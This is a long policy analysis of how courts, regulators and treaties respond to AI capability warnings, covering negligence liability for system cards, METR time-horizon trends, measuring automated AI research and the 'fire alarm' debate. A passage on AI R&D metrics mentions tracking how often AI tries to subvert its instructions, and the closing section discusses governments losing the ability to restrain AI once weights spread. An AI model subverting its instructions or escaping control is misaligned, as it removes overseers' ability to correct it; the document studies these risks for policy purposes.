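Ontario has gone further than the American committee. Its Civil Rules Committee consulted lawyers in 2025 and has since sent proposed rules to the province's attorney general for approval, according to The Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). The rules would require parties to disclose which AI system they used, how its developer trained it and what prompts they gave it. Toronto's lawyers objected, as the American sceptics had, that existing rules already cover AI. Ontario's committee went ahead despite this objection, so the American delay was a choice and not simply a result of the state of the evidence.

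### When a warning shows what a company knew

A warning can also matter in a lawsuit after someone has been hurt. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. A defendant that wrote or received a warning will find it much harder to claim it did not know about the risk.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model that can break into waterworks, describes this skill in the system card but sells the model without a safeguard, and a criminal uses it to cut off a town's water. The town's lawyers would quote the system card prominently in their complaint, but they would still have to prove that the missing safeguard made a difference. The developer could reply that the criminal would have succeeded with a rival's model, much as Anthropic argued about the flaws Amazon found with Fable 5.

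The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for reasonable care in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Say a safeguard for Heron costs $2 million and an attack would do $500 million of damage. If the developer has good reason to put the probability at 0.1 percent, the expected loss is $0.5 million and it may skip the safeguard. If its own tests then raise the probability to 1 percent, the expected loss is $5 million and skipping the safeguard is negligent. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows how a test result can turn the same decision from reasonable to careless.

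A developer's decision that a model has crossed a capability threshold could help either side in a lawsuit. When Anthropic and OpenAI said they could not rule out dangerous abilities, they put on record that they had considered the danger. They also added safeguards, which is evidence of care. A developer would be in the worst position if it announced that a model had crossed a threshold and then released it without the safeguards its own policy required.

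An outsider's warning counts as notice only if the company received it. The evidence committee's report explains relevance with nearly the same example: a statement offered to prove what someone was thinking matters only if that person heard it. A tester who wants her letter to count should therefore send it to a named person and keep proof of delivery. American courts can admit such a letter to show that the company had been warned, without accepting it as proof that the warning was true. A warning can therefore put pressure on a developer even when no regulator has the authority to act on it.

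In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company's monitoring software had flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm while ChatGPT kept the conversations going. OpenAI denies responsibility. The alleged flags concerned one identifiable user, so they are much easier to connect to the harm than a system card, which describes what a model might do with any user.

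### Does liability punish disclosure?

If candid system cards give plaintiffs their strongest evidence, developers have a reason to write vague ones. American law already addresses a similar problem in Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which generally bars plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent before it, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The rule covers a safeguard that a developer adds after an attack, but not a warning that the developer published beforehand.

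But vagueness would not help a developer much, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents during a lawsuit. A test result left out of the system card may come out anyway, and the omission will make it look worse. A developer worried about lawsuits would be safer never running the test, or never letting outsiders run it. That would weaken detection, which is the first step from warning to response.

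Negligence law partly addresses this problem because it also covers dangers that a careful company should have discovered. If every other leading developer tests for an ability, one that doesn't will struggle to show that its ignorance was reasonable. This works less well for new kinds of danger that nobody tests for yet, where an early warning would be most valuable. For those dangers, lawmakers could stop plaintiffs from using the mere fact of a disclosure against a developer, while still letting them challenge what the developer did afterwards. A general immunity for companies that disclose would go too far, because a developer could then publish a warning and ignore it without liability.

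### Challenging an order based on a warning

The Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave a court the chance to review a government's response to an AI alert. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, a legal-software company, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June 2026. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The suit came 11 days after the order, and the government lifted the controls seven days later, which left very little time for a judge to rule while they were in force.

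Judges don't usually decide disputes about orders that no longer exist. Legion could answer that Commerce had kept the right to reimpose the controls, so the same harm might return.

Legion also had to trace its losses to the government, since Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone. Legion's Canadian developers gave it a stronger basis for doing so, because the order applied to them directly. Thubron writes that these developers remained cut off after Anthropic restored Fable 5 with nationality checks. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the model returned only after the controls had ended.

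Courts' deference to the government is the larger obstacle. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies, so a plaintiff generally has to argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. A plaintiff could make such an argument about whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an "export". The government's position on that question was weak, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, federal judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

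Judges are very reluctant to second-guess the executive's predictions about national security, particularly when some of the evidence is secret. A judge could therefore have cancelled or upheld the order without asking whether Amazon's warning about Fable 5 was right. Such lawsuits can keep officials within the law, but they are a poor way to find out whether a warning was a false alarm.

### Satellite images in Brazilian courts

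Brazilian courts have more experience with evidence from a monitoring system. In 2017 federal prosecutors launched Amazônia Protege, a programme that compares INPE's annual deforestation maps with land registers. They use the matches to file civil suits in bulk, seeking compensation and restoration of the forest. In 2021 the National Council of Justice, which oversees the judiciary, recommended that judges use satellite data as evidence in environmental cases.

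An image can prove that a particular plot lost forest between two dates, but it seldom shows who cut the trees down. This matters less under Brazilian law, because the duty to repair environmental damage doesn't depend on fault and passes to later owners of the land. Prosecutors have sued without naming a defendant, so that anyone who later claims the plot also faces the suit for damages. Some judges dismissed those suits at first, but the Superior Court of Justice has since allowed the approach.

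The law thus settles in advance what the image proves and who is responsible for it. A court handling an AI incident has neither advantage. The records of what a model did usually belong to its developer, and the developer, the company running the model and the user can each blame the other two.

Even with those advantages, the suits come too late to prevent the clearing at issue, because prosecutors start from the annual map and a contested case then takes more time. By then, prosecutors can ask only for money and replanting.

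## Gradual trends and sudden events as warnings

Most official responses to AI in 2026 followed a specific event, such as the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview or Amazon's report about Fable 5. The abilities behind those events had been growing for years, and several groups were measuring the growth. If institutions respond only to events, a danger that grows steadily could become very large before anyone acts.

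Nobody can run a clean test, which would expose two similar governments to the same increase in danger, one in a single jump and the other in small steps, and compare what they did. The available evidence comes from experiments on how people read graphs, from what people write about the weather, and from one treaty.

### The same trend as a curve and as a yes or no

In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people in the United States about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. A random half then saw a graph of the average winter temperature for each year from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen in each of those years. The researchers made the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends, and the underlying change was steady in both.

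People who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10, and people who saw temperatures rated it at 6.6. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a moderate effect, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 and a 95 percent interval from 0.26 to 0.54. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means that a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61 percent of the time. Oddly, the lake group also thought the temperature had changed more than the temperature group did.

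A second experiment, with 398 people, suggests why. In the lake group, 73 percent said the data contained a point of sudden change, compared with 56 percent of the temperature group, though neither graph contained one. A statistical model built to find change points also detected sudden change where there was none. In both groups, people who thought they saw a sudden change rated the effect of climate change higher. A steady rise in temperature is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between years, whereas a run of ice-free winters looks like a sudden and lasting change.

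The result held up in a replication, in a version that added a trend line to the temperature graph, and in a test with records from five real lakes. Those lakes had the strongest trends in the set, so a typical lake might produce a weaker effect. People may also care more about skating than about temperature. When Liu and colleagues replaced "froze" with a plain temperature label, the wording made a difference when the trend was unclear but not when it was obvious.

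The lake graph in these experiments made a gradual change look sudden. Whether institutions respond more to changes that are actually sudden is a slightly different question. The participants also spent about two minutes on the task and only gave ratings. An official with a staff and a budget may read graphs more carefully, or may care more about how voters will interpret them.

Applying the result to AI is an analogy, although a similar test would be easy to design. One group could see the length of task that the best model completed each year, and another could see whether that model could finish a day's work. Testers already report results in both ways. In the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed 38 percent more steps on average than the next best model, and it was also the first to finish. The second finding is far more alarming, perhaps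 rightly, since an attacker who gets most of the way through a network may gain nothing.

Developers' capability thresholds also reduce a gradual trend to a yes-or-no judgment. They seem to help a company act on the trend before that judgment is made, since OpenAI planned stronger biology safeguards a month before it treated any model as having reached the High threshold.

### How quickly people get used to a change

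Another disadvantage of a slow trend is that people's idea of what is normal changes with it. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, used 2.18 billion Twitter posts to measure how fast this happens. The posts came from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, the researchers counted the posts about weather and compared that number with the local temperature that week and in the same week of earlier years.

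People posted more about temperatures that were unusual for the place and season. But if a county had the same unusual temperature year after year, the extra posts disappeared in about five years. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years.

People might have stopped posting about the weather because they had adapted to it, for instance by buying air conditioners. Moore and colleagues checked this by measuring how positive or negative people's other posts were. Extreme temperatures still made those posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so people apparently found the weather just as unpleasant as before but no longer thought it worth mentioning.

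This is an observational study, so something else that varied between warming and cooling counties could explain part of the pattern. Moore and colleagues controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users and permanent differences between counties. Twitter users are not typical of the population, and the estimates for hot weather are less precise than those for cold. The researchers note that storms and floods may be harder to get used to than temperatures.

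In their projection for the rest of the century, the United States gets much hotter under high emissions, but a typical year is only slightly warmer than expected when measured against a baseline that keeps moving. About a quarter of years even seem cool.

AI abilities grow much faster than temperatures, so a moving baseline would not hide their growth altogether, but it could still stop concern from growing. Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, and people compare each new model with the best one from a year earlier. A new model that can complete day-long tasks then looks eight times as capable as the old one, but so did last year's model, which could complete hour-long tasks. The danger may have changed a great deal over that year, even though people saw the same rate of improvement.

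### The ozone hole and the 1987 treaty

The usual historical example of a sudden signal is the hole in the ozone layer. In May 1985, British scientists reported in Nature that ozone over Antarctica was collapsing every spring. According to the National Security Archive (2024), formal negotiations began in December 1986, and dozens of countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. That was 28 months after the report, which is very fast for a global treaty. By comparison, scientists had described the greenhouse effect by 1896, but the first agreement with binding limits on greenhouse gases, the Kyoto Protocol, came in 1997.

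However, work toward the Montreal Protocol had begun before the ozone hole was reported. Two chemists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. According to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*, the Vienna Convention, adopted two months before the Nature paper, had given the UN Environment Programme the power to start negotiating a protocol. The protocol came 13 years after the chemists' warning.

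The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, also gave the ozone hole little credit for the treaty. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) told the US Senate that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and could have had natural causes. The case for the treaty rested instead on predictions of future damage. Firm proof that CFCs were responsible came in March 1988, six months after the signing, and governments then tightened the treaty well beyond what anyone in Montreal had expected.

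His account may understate the hole's influence. NASA had turned the measurements into vivid satellite maps, and delegates saw them in informal presentations even though the negotiators had agreed to leave the hole out of the formal discussion. The hole probably added some urgency to an existing process, but nobody can say how much later the treaty would have come without it.

The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole nearly failed as a warning because it was so extreme. Benedick recalls that the British team hesitated to publish a result so hard to believe. American and Japanese satellites had also recorded the collapse, but their software discarded readings far below the models' range. The software might have kept the readings from a gradual decline. The cause built up gradually, as chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled over several decades without visible effect, until it crossed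 a threshold that no one had predicted.

Ozone and climate differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of suddenness. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, explains the two outcomes mainly by what American officials thought the United States would gain and lose from each treaty. For ozone, the expected benefits so far exceeded the costs that the country would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. American companies were also leading the search for substitutes. For climate, prominent studies suggested that the United States would lose from the Kyoto Protocol even if everyone complied.

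Daniel Magraw, whose objections appear in a summary of the 2008 edition of Sunstein's article, thought even this comparison understated how different the two problems are, and he distrusted cost-benefit analysis. Still, Sunstein's explanation doesn't depend on a sudden event. A gradual warning about a problem that was cheap to solve might have led to a treaty almost as quickly.

The same reasoning applies to AI. A country that repairs flaws in its banks' software benefits whatever other countries do, as the United States did when it cut CFCs. Slowing AI development looks more like the Kyoto Protocol, because whoever slows down is at a disadvantage and rivals may gain. A sudden alert about AI would therefore be more likely to lead to repairs than to a slowdown, which is roughly what happened after Mythos Preview.

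### METR's time horizon

The best-known gradual signal in AI is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). To estimate it, METR gives the same software tasks to people and AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure. Several engineers, typically about four, attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead. Each model tries every task several times.

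METR fits a curve to the results for each model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects how capable the model is, and β reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. If α is 6 and β is 1, the horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. The same model has an 80 percent chance of success only on tasks that take a person about 24 minutes or less. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model is reliable on hour-long tasks.

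The estimated trend is faster for more recent periods. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later revised its tasks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes the new estimates of the doubling time as 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (95 percent interval 162 to 223) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). In its Time Horizon 1.1 release, METR (2026) put the figure at 89 days since 2024.

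*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes that the growth is exponential. In METR's original fit, a straight line on a logarithmic scale accounted for nearly all the variation between models (R² = 0.98). But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just as straight on that scale, so a good fit to past models can't show when growth will slow.

Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential pattern but question whether equal steps along it reflect equal improvements. They found that tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A modest improvement can therefore take a model from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold rise, requires a much larger one. Some of the early jumps on METR's chart were probably less impressive than they looked.

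The main problem now is measuring long time horizons. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person 8 hours or more, and none takes over 30. A model that can do nearly all of them would get much the same results whether its horizon was 20 hours or 200.

The uncertainty was already large below that limit. In a January note (METR, 2026), a researcher wrote that estimates had historically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, and reported having no idea whether one Claude model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The researcher added that horizons for tasks such as operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. In March, METR (2026) calculated that fitting other reasonable curves would cut the 50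 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent, and could double their 80 percent horizons.

The length of METR's tasks limits how the trend can be used as a trigger. Sarma and colleagues proposed a multi-week software project as the trigger, but even two working weeks are about 80 hours, well over twice the length of METR's longest task. METR's current test therefore can't show whether a model has reached that trigger, although the test came into use partly to give this kind of warning.

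### Has the trend changed any decisions?

Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart helped start the campaign for a slowdown before the summer of 2026, and name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders among the advocates. They mention this in passing and do not test it. The claim is plausible, since Anthropic cited the same kind of trend in its June warning, but it concerns advocacy rather than a response by an institution.

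An official order or rule that cited the trend as its reason would be better evidence. In their joint statement in May, the British authorities referred to a "step-change" instead, although they could have cited the rapid trend behind it. They may have thought a step-change gave banks a clearer reason to act that month.

Legislatures have a particular difficulty with this trend. Suppose a law takes 18 months from its first hearing to the day it takes effect.

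| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth of the horizon in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 months | METR's original estimate since 2019 | 6 times |
| 196 days | METR's revised estimate for 2019–2025 | 7 times |
| 131 days | METR's estimate since 2023 | 18 times |
| About 4 months | Anthropic in June 2026 | 23 times |
| 89 days | METR's estimate since 2024 | About 70 times |

If the horizon is 16 hours at the first hearing, a four-month doubling time takes it to 368 hours, or about nine working weeks, by the time the law applies. An 89-day doubling time takes it to 28 working weeks. The gap between these results is wider than METR's usual error of a factor of two. The 89-day figure covers the shortest period and is the riskiest to extrapolate, but even under the slowest estimate, models would be several times as capable when the law applies as they were at the hearings.

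A rule about computing power has the same problem. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers a ban on training models with more than a set amount of computing. He cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, or 5 to 465 over 18 months. A limit that was right at the first hearing would be at least five times too high when it took effect. Legislators can avoid some of this by letting an agency adjust the limit, but they then have to trust the agency to do so.

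### Measuring automated AI research

AI systems that do AI research could speed up all these trends at once. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls for companies to track the automation of AI research directly, because benchmarks mostly test programming and are a poor measure of how much faster a real laboratory works. It proposes 14 measures, some of which track how far automation has gone, such as how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs and how much of its budget goes to computing instead of staff. Others track human control, such as how often AI makes high-stakes decisions and how often it tries to subvert its instructions.

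No single measure is enough. Chan and colleagues cite a figure from Alphabet that AI generates half of the new code at Google. That doesn't mean AI does half of the research, because people may still choose the experiments, check the code and interpret the results. A simple formula for the overall speed-up makes the difference clear:

S = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI takes over half of a company's research work and does it five times as fast, the research as a whole goes only 1.67 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the overall pace would only double, so in practice a company needs to automate more than half of its research to double its pace. A shortage of computing power for experiments could limit the speed-up further.

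A sustained doubling in the pace of progress is a reasonable threshold for a serious response, and much more cautious than OpenAI's example for its Critical level, which is a fivefold speed-up. However, a doubling would be hard to detect from outside. Suppose the time horizon had been doubling every four months and began doubling every two. After four months it would be twice as long as the old trend predicted, which is within METR's usual error. After eight months it would have grown sixteenfold, to four times what the old trend predicted, and the acceleration would be fairly clear. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than single readings, so a careful observer might notice sooner, but confirming that the acceleration was sustained would also take some time.

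Company records could reveal the change earlier. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting of the sensitive measures, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Sarma and colleagues would reconsider their assumptions once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also explain that companies may not volunteer the data, because a company that reports alone gives its rivals information and may attract regulators. A shared duty to report removes part of that disadvantage. If the figures arrived monthly, officials could learn that progress had sped up without waiting for an impressive new model.

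### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, argued that no event would ever settle whether artificial general intelligence was near. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1960s experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. When students were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. In groups of three, somebody reported it only 38 percent of the time. If the three had acted independently, somebody would have reported it about 98 percent of the time (1 − 0.25³). Each student saw that the others looked calm and concluded that there was no emergency.

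Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets people leave without looking foolish, since everyone knows that the others have heard it too. He predicted that nothing would do this for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He expected experts to keep disagreeing about how near it was and to explain why each milestone did not count. Even the people building the technology might not know how near it was. Wilbur Wright, for example, told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

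Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, replied in 2021 with *Beyond Fire Alarms*. She agreed that people in groups can wait for one another to act, but doubted that they need an alarm in Yudkowsky's strict sense. Societies respond to many large dangers without one, as evidence accumulates and concern becomes more respectable. Accidents, expert reports and public statements can each have a small part of an alarm's effect. The ozone treaty fits her view quite well, since governments signed it while scientists were still arguing about the hole.

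The events of 2026 support part of each argument. Yudkowsky has been right so far if a fire alarm has to convince everyone, because nothing that year produced general agreement. President Trump dismissed even the appeals that followed the break-in at Hugging Face.

His explanation fits events less well. Fear of embarrassment can't be what holds people back when employees and chief executives of competing developers publicly ask for help to slow down. Grace's idea of partial alarms fits better. Mythos Preview and the break-in each seem to have made the next warning easier to voice, although executives also had commercial reasons to speak. The developers say the remaining obstacle is competition, which the students in the smoky room didn't face because none of them lost anything if another one stayed.

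Neither argument has been fully tested, because both concern AI more capable than the models of 2026. An unmistakable event may still come, but it could come too late to be useful. Barnett argues that governments may unknowingly pass the point after which they can no longer restrain AI. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors could find, but running the finished model takes only a few. A dangerous model's weights fit on an ordinary storage drive, and no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.
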